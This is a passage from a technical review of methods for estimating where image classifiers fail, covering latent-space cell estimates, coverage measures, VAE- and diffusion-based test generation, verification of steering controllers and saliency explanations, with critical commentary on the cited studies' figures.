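| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53 | 23.81 | 23.44 |

In the main example, weighting raises the estimated error rate from 0.30% to 0.49% because the data are densest near the class boundary, where most errors occur.

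The difference between 0.49% and the test error of 1.80% is harder to explain. If the test points come from the operational profile, the ordinary test error already estimates $\lambda$, without any cells. Zhao and colleagues take the low cell errors as a sign that the classifier is robust, but the majority vote may be hiding errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the two error rates differ almost tenfold for the sparse points and much less for the dense ones. The smoothing could also contribute, because the Gaussian bumps in the main example have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, and spread the profile well beyond the data.

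The published upper bound for the main example is 0.4899%, and the estimate is 0.4891%. The bound should be the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which is 0.88% with the published variance of 0.000004. The published bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is used as the standard deviation, so either the column has the wrong label or someone left out the square root. The other two synthetic data sets show the same pattern.

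### From two dimensions to images

A grid over the pixels of an image would have far too many cells, so Zhao and colleagues use a VAE to estimate the operational profile. They encode MNIST in 8 latent variables and CIFAR-10 in 16, divide the latent space into cells and estimate the density there. They measure the error in pixel space by decoding points from a latent cell, randomly changing the pixels within a small distance and counting the wrong predictions.

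Even in the latent space, the grid is far too large to evaluate in full. If each of 8 latent axes runs from −3 to 3 and is divided into steps of 0.1, the grid has $60^8$, or about 170 trillion, cells. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the 170,000 cells with the highest operational probability, or roughly one cell in every billion. At 0.43 seconds per cell, the evaluation takes about 20 hours on one machine. The 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 take about 43 hours.

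They suggest evaluating enough cells to cover 99% of the profile and assuming the classifier is always wrong in the rest. This is safe, but it adds a percentage point to the estimated error, too much for a classifier that must be right 99.9% of the time.

The estimated error rate for CIFAR-10 is 23.44%, although the classifier gets only 8.53% of the test photographs wrong. The estimate includes errors on images with random pixel changes, so it reflects the error rate in actual use only if real photographs vary in this way, which is the sixth assumption.

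The longer version of the work, by Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replaces the densest cells with a random sample. It encodes all $n$ images in the data set, picks $k$ of them at random, measures the error $\lambda_i$ around each, and takes a weighted average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{w_1\lambda_1 + w_2\lambda_2 + \dots + w_k\lambda_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

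The weight $w_i$ is the estimated operational probability at image $i$. This lets unusual images into the sample, but it seems to count the profile twice. If the images already come from the operational profile, as the method assumes, common kinds of image already appear more often in the random sample, and the weights increase their influence again. In the three-cell example, with cells of equal volume, each cell would be weighted by its squared share (0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025) instead of its share. The estimate would be 1.5% instead of 3.7%, because the cell with 40% errors would have almost no weight. On MNIST, Dong and colleagues' weighted estimate is much lower than the unweighted one. They attribute this to an uneven profile, but the unweighted average may be the better estimate.

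Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. For CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimate of $\lambda$. The ordinarily trained classifier is therefore the better choice for ordinary photographs, though the adversarially trained one might be better for heavily distorted ones. For a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training lowered the average precision of detection from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they concluded that it may have made the robot less reliable.

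### How many tests a cell needs

Counting real test errors avoids the majority vote and the artificial pixel changes, but it takes many labelled images. After 20 tests without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, because $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05. Gogulapati used the same calculation to certify thresholds. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without an error in each cell, or almost two million labelled images for a grid of 6,561 cells.

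The choice of interval also matters in small cells. The simplest formula, the Wald interval, is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. After 20 tests without an error, it runs from 0 to 0, as if the classifier were certain to be perfect there. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%. (The upper end is higher than 14% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for each side.)

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared such intervals in simulations based on 19 models and 12 medical classification tasks. For accuracy with 25 or fewer images, the Wilson interval was the best, the Wald interval did poorly, and the exact binomial interval was wider than necessary. With ten images, even a good interval was typically about 0.5 wide, so a classifier with an observed accuracy of 70% could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. Reducing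 the width to 0.1 typically took about 250 images.

With many cells, some will show high error rates by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5% everywhere, and each of 200 cells has 20 tests. About 72 cells will show no errors, and about three will show an error rate of 20% or more. On a coloured map, these three would look like failure regions.

With the same correction for multiple tests as in Gogulapati's study, a cell needs at least seven errors in 20 test examples to count as having an error rate above 5%. A cell with a true error rate of 20%, four times the average, reaches seven errors only about 9% of the time, so the correction removes false alarms but also hides most cells with error rates this high. It's usually better to look for suspicious cells in one half of the data and test only those few on the other half, or on newly labelled images.

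Studies of patient groups have the same problem. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two models rank patients in different subgroups, but only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough data for a reliable comparison. The subgroup with the largest apparent difference had a very uncertain estimate. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, addresses this problem by using both the size of each difference and its p-value to choose which subgroups to display.

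Larger groups make real differences easier to detect. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) clustered about 22,000 test X-rays into 15 groups and found accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92, compared with 0.87 overall. The smallest group had 223 images, and the interval around 0.61 was only ±0.03.

Another option is to pool information across cells. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits one regression to all groups instead of estimating each separately, and gets much more accurate estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. On a latent map, one could similarly model the error rate as a smooth function of position, but smoothing can hide a small failure region with sharp edges.

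### Latent coverage

A cell without test images has no error estimate. Byun and Rayadurgam propose manifold combination coverage, the share of cells that contain at least one encoded test image. They divide each of $\kappa$ latent axes into $k$ sections with equal probability under the Gaussian prior. For $k = 3$, the cuts are at about −0.43 and 0.43. Each combination of sections is a cell, so there are $k^\kappa$ cells.

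Their VAE for handwritten digits had 8 latent variables, so dividing each axis into three sections gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ cells. They compared latent coverage with neuron coverage and neuron boundary coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a classifier's neurons that at least one test image activates above a threshold. Neuron boundary coverage counts neuron outputs outside the range seen in training.

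| Measure | Images of a single digit (%) | All ten digits (%) | Association with the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent coverage | 14.1 to 29.9 | 83.6 | 0.83 |
| Neuron coverage | 73.3 to 73.4 | 73.5 | 0.13 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.5 to 6.7 | 14.6 | 0.42 |

The last column is Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). Neuron coverage is practically useless here because a test set containing only the digit 1 scores as high as a test set containing all ten digits. Latent coverage detects that the other nine digits are missing.

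A high association with the digit doesn't show that latent coverage helps to find errors, though, because a VAE that puts different digits in different places will produce it whether or not the classifier has weaknesses. Researchers have tested this link for neuron coverage. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) cites evidence that raising neuron coverage can fail to expose more defects, so its own experiments judge a set of tests by the failures it exposes. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) found that neuron coverage also saturates in language models. With a low threshold, it was 0.966, 0.955 and 0.949 for three test sets on Llama 2.

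Full latent coverage may not be a sensible goal. Byun and Rayadurgam used 28,000 images per digit, or 280,000 in all, and about 1,080 cells were still empty. If the encodings had followed the prior, each cell would have received about 43 images and almost none would have been empty. Some of the empty cells may represent combinations of latent values that no real digit has, and a tester can't tell from the coverage figure which ones represent missing tests.

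The figure also depends on $\kappa$ and $k$, which Byun and Rayadurgam say they chose arbitrarily. With 16 variables instead of 8, there would be about 43 million cells, and 280,000 images could cover at most 0.7% of them.

A later method, Input Distribution Coverage, avoids this growth by covering combinations of only a few axes at a time. With 8 axes of three sections each, covering every pair of axes means covering 28 × 9 = 252 combinations. With 16 axes there are 1,080, which is still manageable. According to *TEASMA* (2023), the method also has the advantage of ignoring out-of-distribution inputs, which can inflate neuron coverage. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) classes both latent methods as black-box criteria because they need no access to the classifier's internals.

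Pairs of axes are also useful for a reliability map. With 1,000 test images, an average of 111 fall in each of a pair's nine combinations, compared with 0.15 in each of the 6,561 full cells. Using pairs may dilute a failure that requires three factors at once, but the error rates are based on enough images to be meaningful.

### Accuracy against latent distance

One can also group inputs by their distance from a point where the classifier does well, instead of dividing the space into cells. In the workshop paper *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) do this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), not a VAE. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They trained StyleGAN2 on MNIST digits, half of which had added blur and noise.

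Le Coz and colleagues first looked for the latent dimensions that affect the classifier most. For each generated image, they computed the gradient of the true class's score with respect to every latent dimension, then averaged over many images. Dimensions that can lower the score a lot ranked highest. Among the top ten, some added noise, some deformed the digit, some hid part of it and one made it fainter. To check the ranking, they compared correctly and incorrectly classified images. The two groups had clearly different values on the top dimensions but not on randomly chosen ones.

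Next, they measured how far each image was from the centre of the correctly classified ones and plotted accuracy against this distance. Accuracy fell as distance grew, and it fell faster for a classifier trained only on clean digits than for one trained on the corrupted set. Accuracy was also lower for 3s and 9s than for 0s and 7s. It fell steadily with distance when they used about 100 influential dimensions, but not when they used most or all of the dimensions, presumably because those that don't affect the classifier add noise to the distance.

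Such a curve needs far fewer images than a grid, because the whole test set can be divided among just ten distance bins. But it puts a blurred 4 and a deformed 4 in the same bin if they are equally far from the centre, so it shows how quickly accuracy falls with distance but not in which direction. It is also limited to generated images, and Le Coz and colleagues removed the most distant ones because they were poor in quality and too few. Placing a real image on the curve would require finding the latent point that generates it, which a GAN can't do directly because it has no encoder. A VAE does have one, so real labelled test images could be placed on the curve directly.

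### Proving a property for a whole region

All the estimates so far come from samples, so an error between two tested points can go unnoticed. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses a VAE to define the regions. Its method, SEVIN, is for controllers that turn a camera image into a steering value, not for classifiers.

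The researchers recorded 80-by-64 grey images and steering values in the CARLA driving simulator, and trained a VAE with 8 latent variables and a prior of 16 Gaussians. For each range of steering values, such as all turns to one side, they took the matching latent points within two standard deviations of their mean and formed the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. They then connected the VAE's decoder $D$ to the controller $F$, so that the combined network $F(D(z))$ maps a latent point $z$ to a steering value. A verification program calculates bounds on this value over the whole region and checks them against the permitted range.

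Parameshwaran and Wang tested two controllers on five specifications. Two required the controller to steer to the correct side, and three required the steering value to stay within a narrower range. With clean images, both controllers satisfied all five. When image brightness varied from 80% to 120%, the smaller controller, NvidiaNet, failed the specification for steering values between 0.1 and 0.4. The larger one, ResNet18, satisfied all five until the brightness range reached 50% to 150%, having passed at 60% to 140%. It then failed the 0.1 to 0.4 specification and one of the two that required steering to the correct side.

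Most checks took less than a second. Verifying the steering direction in pixel space took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds in the latent space at the mildest brightness level. But the two checks prove different things, because the pixel check covers every image whose pixel values are within certain limits, including many that no camera would produce, while the latent check covers only images the decoder can produce.

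That restriction is the proof's main weakness. Decoded images form an eight-dimensional surface in a space of 5,120 pixels, and a real camera image will almost never lie exactly on it. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller's output for a reconstruction is close to its output for the original, and aim for a difference of about 1%. One can measure this difference only on a sample of test images, so the guarantee for real images is statistical. The convex hull also leaves out the most unusual images, on which a controller is probably most likely to fail.

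It's also unclear how independent the check is of the controller, because the paper describes the steering values that define the regions as the simulator's recorded actions in one place and as the controller's outputs in another. If they are the controller's outputs, the proof shows only that the controller behaves consistently between points, which it could do even if its steering were wrong.

The same approach could work for a classifier, with the requirement that the correct class has the highest score throughout a region. But each region would only pass or fail, and a single misclassified point would make it fail. A region with one error in a million inputs and a region with 40% errors would both fail, so a reliability map would still need the error counts.

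## Generating inputs to find where a classifier fails

A collected test set always leaves parts of the latent space untested, which appear as empty cells in measurements of latent coverage. A good classifier also makes few errors on it. A digit classifier with 99.15% accuracy gets 85 of 10,000 test images wrong, or about nine per digit, which is hardly enough to see what the errors have in common.

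A decoder can produce any number of new images, and with a conditional VAE each one has an intended label. If the tester chooses a 7 and the classifier predicts a 1, either the classifier is wrong or the decoder has produced a bad 7. The main difficulty with this method is telling these two cases apart.

### Random sampling

The simplest approach is to decode random latent points and keep the images that the classifier gets wrong. Byun and Rayadurgam did this for a classifier with 99.15% accuracy on MNIST validation digits. They used two conditional VAEs with 32 latent variables, training the first on the images and the second on the first's latent points, which makes random draws less likely to land in holes in the first latent space.

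They generated 300,256 digits in about six minutes, and the classifier's prediction differed from the intended label on 1,000 of them. Checking these by hand took 28 minutes. Of the 1,000, 663 were valid failures, and the other 337 either were confusing even to a person or had the wrong label.

The apparent error rate was 0.33% on the generated digits, or 0.22% counting only the valid failures, compared with 0.85% on real validation digits. The generated digits were therefore easier on average, probably because the decoder tends to produce typical shapes. The 663 images are useful examples of errors, but their number is a poor measure of how often the classifier fails.

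### Searching for uncertain images

Generating 300 images for each apparent failure seems wasteful, so Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, also searched for latent points whose images made the classifier uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the classifier repeatedly with different neurons switched off. A second term in the search objective favoured points near the origin. Each run of the experiment stopped at 1,000 apparent failures.

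| | Images generated | Time (minutes) | Valid failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 300,256 | 5.7 | 663 |
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 17.8 | 310 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 12,128 | 7.0 | 687 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 23.2 | 542 |

On MNIST, searching for images that made the classifier uncertain raised the apparent failure rate from 0.33% to 30%, but it took three times as long and produced fewer than half as many valid failures. Such a search tends to find images that have no right answer, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, and a good classifier should be uncertain about those.

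*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) searches for borderline images. It encodes a real image, then uses a genetic algorithm to find a nearby latent point whose decoded image the classifier puts in a different class. The algorithm repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates. This is the same idea as a counterfactual, with distance measured in the latent space. One image the search found could be read as a 4 or a 9. When random neurons were switched off, the classifier's probabilities varied over five times as much on the images from this search as on ordinary MNIST test images.

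Kang and colleagues also counted how often the search could turn one class into another, which they call the class escape rate. To test this measure, they trained classifiers with some of the labels for 0 and 1 mixed up. The escape rate between the two digits rose clearly at levels of mixing that barely affected the error rate on the test set. Comparing classifiers this way can be informative even if the generated images are ambiguous, because the VAE is the same for every classifier and only the training labels differ.

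### Following the gradient within one class

In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) look for conditions under which a classifier fails on a given class, such as poor lighting, rather than for images between classes. Their main example is a classifier for the 43 types of sign in a collection of German traffic sign images. They trained a conditional VAE with 16 latent variables on about 39,000 of these images. Because the VAE is given the sign type separately, its latent variables can represent factors that all types share, such as brightness and size.

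Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a class $c$ and draw a latent point $z$, with each coordinate uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.
2. Decode the point as an image of class $c$, run the classifier and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the latent point.
3. Move every coordinate by 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss, but never more than 0.5 from where it started.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 20 moves, then decode the final point.
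5. Keep the images for which the classifier gives the intended class a low probability, and cluster their latent points.

If $\delta$ is the total shift so far, each move is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, L(C(D(z+\delta,\,c)),\,c)\big)\Big)$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $C$ the classifier, $L$ its loss, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The clip function resets any shift beyond the limit to the limit. Suppose a point starts at 0.3 on a brightness axis and more brightness always raises the loss. After ten moves it reaches 0.8 and stays there. Adversarial attacks such as BIM use nearly the same procedure on pixels. The method needs the classifier's gradient, unlike random sampling or SINVAD's search for borderline images, which use only its outputs.

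The table gives the share of generated images that each classifier got wrong.

| Classifier | Random sampling (%) | Gradient search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary network | 7.8 | 75.9 |
| Traffic signs, stronger network | 1.7 | 44.2 |
| MNIST, ordinary network | 0.2 | 14.7 |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.3 | 23.9 |

The search is also fast. Generating 86,000 signs took about seven minutes.

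A search designed to raise the loss should produce more errors than random sampling, so these results mainly confirm that the optimisation works. They don't show that it finds more valid failures, because Speth and colleagues report no human check of the generated signs. In the MNIST experiment with the uncertainty search, the method with the much higher failure rate found fewer valid failures.

The limit of 0.5 per axis is also less strict than it sounds. A shift of 0.5 on all 16 axes moves the point by 2 units, while a typical draw from the prior is about 4 units from the origin. In one test, every search started at the origin, which gives one starting image per class, and the classifier got all 43 of these images right. The failure rate was 32.6% (14 of the 43 signs) with shifts of up to 0.25 per axis and 65.1% (28 signs) with shifts of up to 0.5. Someone would have to look at the shifted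 images to know whether they still show the intended signs.

Failure rates varied widely between classes. The search made the classifier fail on 1,997 of 2,000 "bicycles crossing" signs but on only 2.6% of "no entry" signs and 15.8% of stop signs. Speth and colleagues attribute the two low rates to the signs' distinctive shapes and colours. They also note that the classifier tended to fail more often on classes with few training images, though with exceptions. However, the VAE learned from the same images, so both its decoder and the classifier may be worse on rare signs.

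### Clustering the failures

For the last step, Speth and colleagues use HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points of any shape, leaves out isolated points, and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. They call each cluster a failure region and decode its centre so that a person can see what the failures have in common.

A cluster of failures doesn't necessarily mark a region of the latent space with a high error rate, because the clustering ignores the images that the classifier got right. If a random sample from the region contained 300 failures, the error rate would be 91% with 30 correct predictions but 3% with 9,700. The search also moves points towards higher loss, which can create dense groups at the edges of the permitted range. Sampling new points evenly from the region and counting both failures and correct predictions would show whether the classifier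 is unusually poor there.

### A test with a planted fault

Speth and colleagues planted a fault in the training data to test whether the clusters could reveal it. They measured the brightness of a 12-pixel border around each training image and gave wrong labels to signs with bright borders. The chance of a wrong label rose from 0 at a chosen threshold to 1 well above it. In the version they used for clustering, this affected about 10% of the training images and lowered the classifier's test accuracy from 89.1% to 80.8%.

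To recognise the fault in the latent space, they then decoded random latent points, kept those whose images had bright borders and averaged their coordinates to get a reference point. They measured each cluster's distance from this point as the largest difference on any one axis between the point and the cluster's centre.

For "no passing" signs, the search found three clusters with the sound classifier, all more than 1.09 from the reference. With the faulty classifier, it found a cluster of 385 images at a distance of 0.41. The centre of this cluster decoded to a sign with bright surroundings, from which a person could plausibly guess what was wrong with the training data.

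The test also favours the method, since Speth and colleagues chose brightness partly because the VAE already encoded it. The result doesn't show how the method performs on a fault that the VAE encodes weakly. The detailed clusters are for one class, which they picked because its failure rate was about average. They report similar results for digits with thick strokes, where the clusters were even better separated.

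The distance measure can also make a broad cluster look like a match. Suppose brightness depends on one axis and the bright images fill the upper half of the range from −1 to 1. The reference point is at 0.5 on that axis and 0 on all the others. A cluster spread evenly over the whole range has its centre at the origin, so it is only 0.5 from the reference even though it is unrelated to brightness. The decoded image is therefore better evidence than the figure of 0.41.

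In a real test, the tester doesn't know the fault and so has no reference point. They must work out from the images which of several clusters, if any, reflects a fault. A harder trial would plant many different faults, including some that the VAE encodes poorly, and ask people who don't know the faults to identify them.

The search affected individual images less than the clusters suggest. In another version of the experiment, where the fault affected 30% of the training images, about 1,000 of 2,000 randomly generated "no passing" signs had bright borders before the search, and about 1,200 did afterward.

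### Why the failures don't give a failure rate

The share of generated images that fail depends heavily on how one generates them. Speth and colleagues varied the range from which they drew the latent points, without any search:

| Range on each axis | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.2 |
| −1 to 1 | 7.9 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 18.1 |
| −2 to 2 | 32.8 |

The same classifier got 10.9% of real test images wrong. Sampling uniformly from about −1.7 to 1.7 would match the prior's variance, but would probably still give a failure rate well above 10.9%. Part of the difference may come from the mix of classes, since the generated set has equally many signs of each type. But for the digits, random sampling gave a failure rate well below the real one, so there isn't a simple correction.

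How much a failure region matters also depends on how often its inputs occur in use, which the operational profile describes. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) therefore estimates the density of real data in a VAE's latent space and searches regions that are both dense and error-prone. The failures it finds are more relevant, but estimating an error rate from them still requires the operational profile and real labelled images.

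To find those images, one can encode a large unlabelled collection, pick out the images that land in a suspected failure region and pay people to label only those. If the region contains 1% of the collection, getting 100 labelled images from it takes 100 labels, instead of about 10,000 with random sampling. If the classifier does no worse on these real images than elsewhere, the decoder probably caused the apparent failures.

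### Whether the image still shows the intended class

An image is valid if a person recognises it as a digit, even if it is not the digit intended. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people judge images from five test generators. The generators had to produce misclassified images of a 5 or of a pizza. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed. The table compares SINVAD with DLFuzz, which makes small changes to the pixels of real images.

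| Images | SINVAD: valid (%) | SINVAD: valid images with the right label (%) | DLFuzz: valid (%) | DLFuzz: valid images with the right label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 58 | 100 | 99 |
| SVHN house numbers | 90 | 9 | 96 | 50 |
| ImageNet pizza | 60 | 83 | 100 | 95 |

On the house numbers, people agreed that 67 of SINVAD's images showed a digit, but only about six of these still showed a 5. In the rest, the search had changed the digit, and the classifier may well have been right about the new one. A conditional VAE should make such changes less common because its decoder receives the class separately, but some of the 337 digits that Byun and Rayadurgam rejected also had wrong labels. The pizza images came from a GAN instead of a VAE, and SINVAD's figures for them are based on only ten images.

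Keeping generated inputs close to typical ones can make more of them valid. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) tests this with a GAN by moving its latent points part of the way towards their average. When the points kept 60% of their original distance from the average, people accepted 20 out of 25 MNIST test images, up from 11 out of 25. The images also became more alike, so there is a trade-off between valid failures and varied ones.

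*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) automates the check by using a VAE to reject generated images that don't resemble the training data. Riccio and Tonella compared two VAE-based validators with human judgement and found 78% agreement. The validators rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers from one generator, although people could read most of them. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including some that people described as showing no real object. Neither validator checks whether the label is right.

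People therefore still need to judge some images, but perhaps not all of them. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) uses active learning, in which a program selects the most useful images for a person to label and learns from those labels. The resulting validator reached an average accuracy of 97%.

### When the decoder causes the error

A blurred image may cause an error that the classifier wouldn't make on a sharp one. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured this incidentally, because their search had to start from images that the classifier got right. The VAE's starting images were reconstructions of real test images. The classifier was right on only 14 of 100 reconstructed teddy bears, although its accuracy on ImageNet is about 75%. On CIFAR-10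 it was right on 39 of 100 reconstructions, compared with an accuracy of about 86% on the photographs themselves. If the search had not excluded the misclassified reconstructions, most of the failures it reported would have been caused by the VAE.

They ran the same genetic search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, and had 364 people judge the results. The table shows how many of 100 starting images from each generator led to a misclassified image that people confirmed as valid and correctly labelled. These figures are for the larger of two step sizes.

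| Data | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The VAE does well on handwritten digits but badly on photographs. The GAN received the class and the diffusion model received a text description, but the VAE was unconditional, so the missing label may explain part of the gap.

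Other attempts ran into the same limit. Byun and colleagues couldn't use their generator on CIFAR-10 because the objects were often unrecognisable. Speth and colleagues gave up on CIFAR-100, where every reconstruction was blurred. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) tried and failed to adapt SINVAD's VAE to ImageNet.

Blur is less likely to explain all the failures on traffic signs, since the classifier got all 43 signs at the origin right, with an average probability of 98.7% for the true class. But images further from the origin may be worse. A simple check would be to compare the classifier's accuracy on real signs with its accuracy on their reconstructions.

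A VAE can drop any small or rare feature, and a missing feature is harder to notice than a blurred one. If stickers on signs confuse the classifier but the VAE has dropped them, no search will produce a sign with a sticker. Nor will a search produce conditions that never occur in the training data. Speth and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend using their method alongside expert-designed tests.

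### Replacing the VAE

Recent test generators for photographs often use diffusion models. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) attach a small trainable network to an otherwise unchanged diffusion model. For each test image, they adjust this network until the classifier predicts a chosen wrong class, while a second loss term keeps the image close to the original.

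On ten ImageNet classes, people judged that 78.7% of the resulting images still showed the right object, compared with 46.3% for an earlier method that also uses a diffusion model and 28.7% for one that uses a GAN. People therefore did not confirm the label for about a fifth of the new method's apparent failures. Only 20 people took part, their agreement was modest, and the earlier diffusion method covered just two of the classes. The new method is also slow, averaging 64 to 98 seconds per image, compared with about 5 milliseconds for Speth and colleagues' much smaller traffic-sign images.

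*DILLEMA* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a language model to alter existing images. In a random sample of 300 altered images, people found only one that no longer matched its label. The sample was drawn from all the generated images, and wrong labels should be more common among the misclassified ones. For driving scenes, pedestrians were still present in 11 of the 13 cases that people checked.

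*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) uses a vector-quantised VAE, which represents an image with entries from a learned list of codes instead of continuous values. The method encodes a real image, moves the encoding a limited distance towards that of an image from another class, replaces the result with the nearest codes and decodes it. It works on ImageNet and needs only the classifier's predictions. However, it counts any changed prediction as a failure, although Duan and colleagues say that such a change isn't definitive proof of an error. Moving towards another class could also change what the image shows, as happened with SINVAD's house numbers.

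With sharper images, one still has to find out what the failures have in common. Clustering generally works worse in high dimensions, and Speth and colleagues cluster points with 16 coordinates, whereas those of the diffusion model that Maryam and colleagues tested have 16,384. One could encode the sharp images with a separate small VAE and cluster them there, but this would work only if that VAE encoded the feature that causes the failures.

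## Comparison with other ways to explain classifiers and find their errors

A VAE can help explain predictions and locate errors, whereas most other methods do only one of these. For example, saliency maps explain one prediction at a time, and slice discovery searches labelled data for groups of inputs on which the classifier makes many errors.

A pneumothorax detector like the one in the first section, which did better on patients who already had a chest drain, can serve as an example for all the methods. We assume that it has learned to treat the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. It gives one treated patient's X-ray a 0.9 probability of pneumothorax, and it misses many collapsed lungs in untreated patients. A useful method would reveal the role of the drain, the group of missed patients, or both.

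In the table, a method reads the classifier if it uses the classifier's gradients or internal activations and not only its predictions.

| Method | Takes in | Returns | Reads the classifier? | Covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | One image | Heat map of influential pixels | Yes | One input | Shows a place but not which property of it matters |
| LIME, SHAP | One input and altered copies of it | A weight for each feature or image region | No | One input | Altered copies may look like nothing in the data |
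| Concept bottleneck model | Images with concept labels | Predicted concepts, and a class computed from them | It is the classifier | Both | Concepts may be missing or wrong |
| Provenance network | Numbered training images | A class and similar training images | It is the classifier | One input | Similar images may not have influenced the prediction |
| Static t-SNE or UMAP map | Many inputs or their activations | Two-dimensional map of those inputs | If fitted to its activations | Population | Distorts distances and can't show new inputs |
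| Slice discovery | Labelled inputs, embeddings and predictions | Groups with many errors | Sometimes | Population | Misses properties that the embedding doesn't encode |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for many inputs | Many features, few of them active per input | Yes | Both | A feature may be present but unused |
| Post hoc VAE | Many inputs and the classifier's outputs | A few latent factors and decoded images | Some versions use gradients | Both | Drops small or rare features |

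### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

A saliency map colours each part of an image by its estimated influence on the prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses gradients with respect to the activations of a hidden layer, which gives a coarser map. For the treated patient, a good map would highlight the drain.

A gradient can be tiny even for a feature that decides the prediction. Suppose the drain raises the classifier's score $s$ from −6 to 6, which raises the probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, from 0.002 to 0.998. At $s = 6$ the probability's slope is only 0.0025, about 1% of its value at $s = 0$, so a gradient map would show the drain as almost irrelevant. This problem is called gradient saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains how to avoid it by adding up the gradients along a path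 that leads to the input.

LIME and SHAP need only the classifier's outputs. LIME hides random regions of an image, records how the probability changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in probability from adding a region, taken over all possible orders of adding the regions. Suppose the probability is 0.1 with both the drain and the lung edge hidden, 0.8 with only the drain visible, 0.3 with only the lung edge visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Adding the drain raises the probability by 0.7 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.65. The lung edge's value is 0.15, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.8.

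These methods work on the original image, so the drain can't be lost in a decoder's reconstruction. But an X-ray with a grey patch over the drain is unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may respond to the patch.

The same problem affects tests of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it identifies what the classifier actually uses. One such test deletes regions of the image, starting with the most highlighted, and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied it to seven saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. The score is the average confidence over the whole deletion, so lower is better. When black replaced the deleted regions, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and deletion in random order scored 0.355, so the Grad-CAM map seemed barely better than random. When the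 deleted regions were instead blocked inside the network, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random deletion scored 0.512.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their figures show a milder effect on the ranking, since Grad-CAM and one other method came first or second with every replacement. The replacement had its largest effect on how much the methods differed from random deletion. The classifier was also right on only 57% of the test scans in a three-class task.

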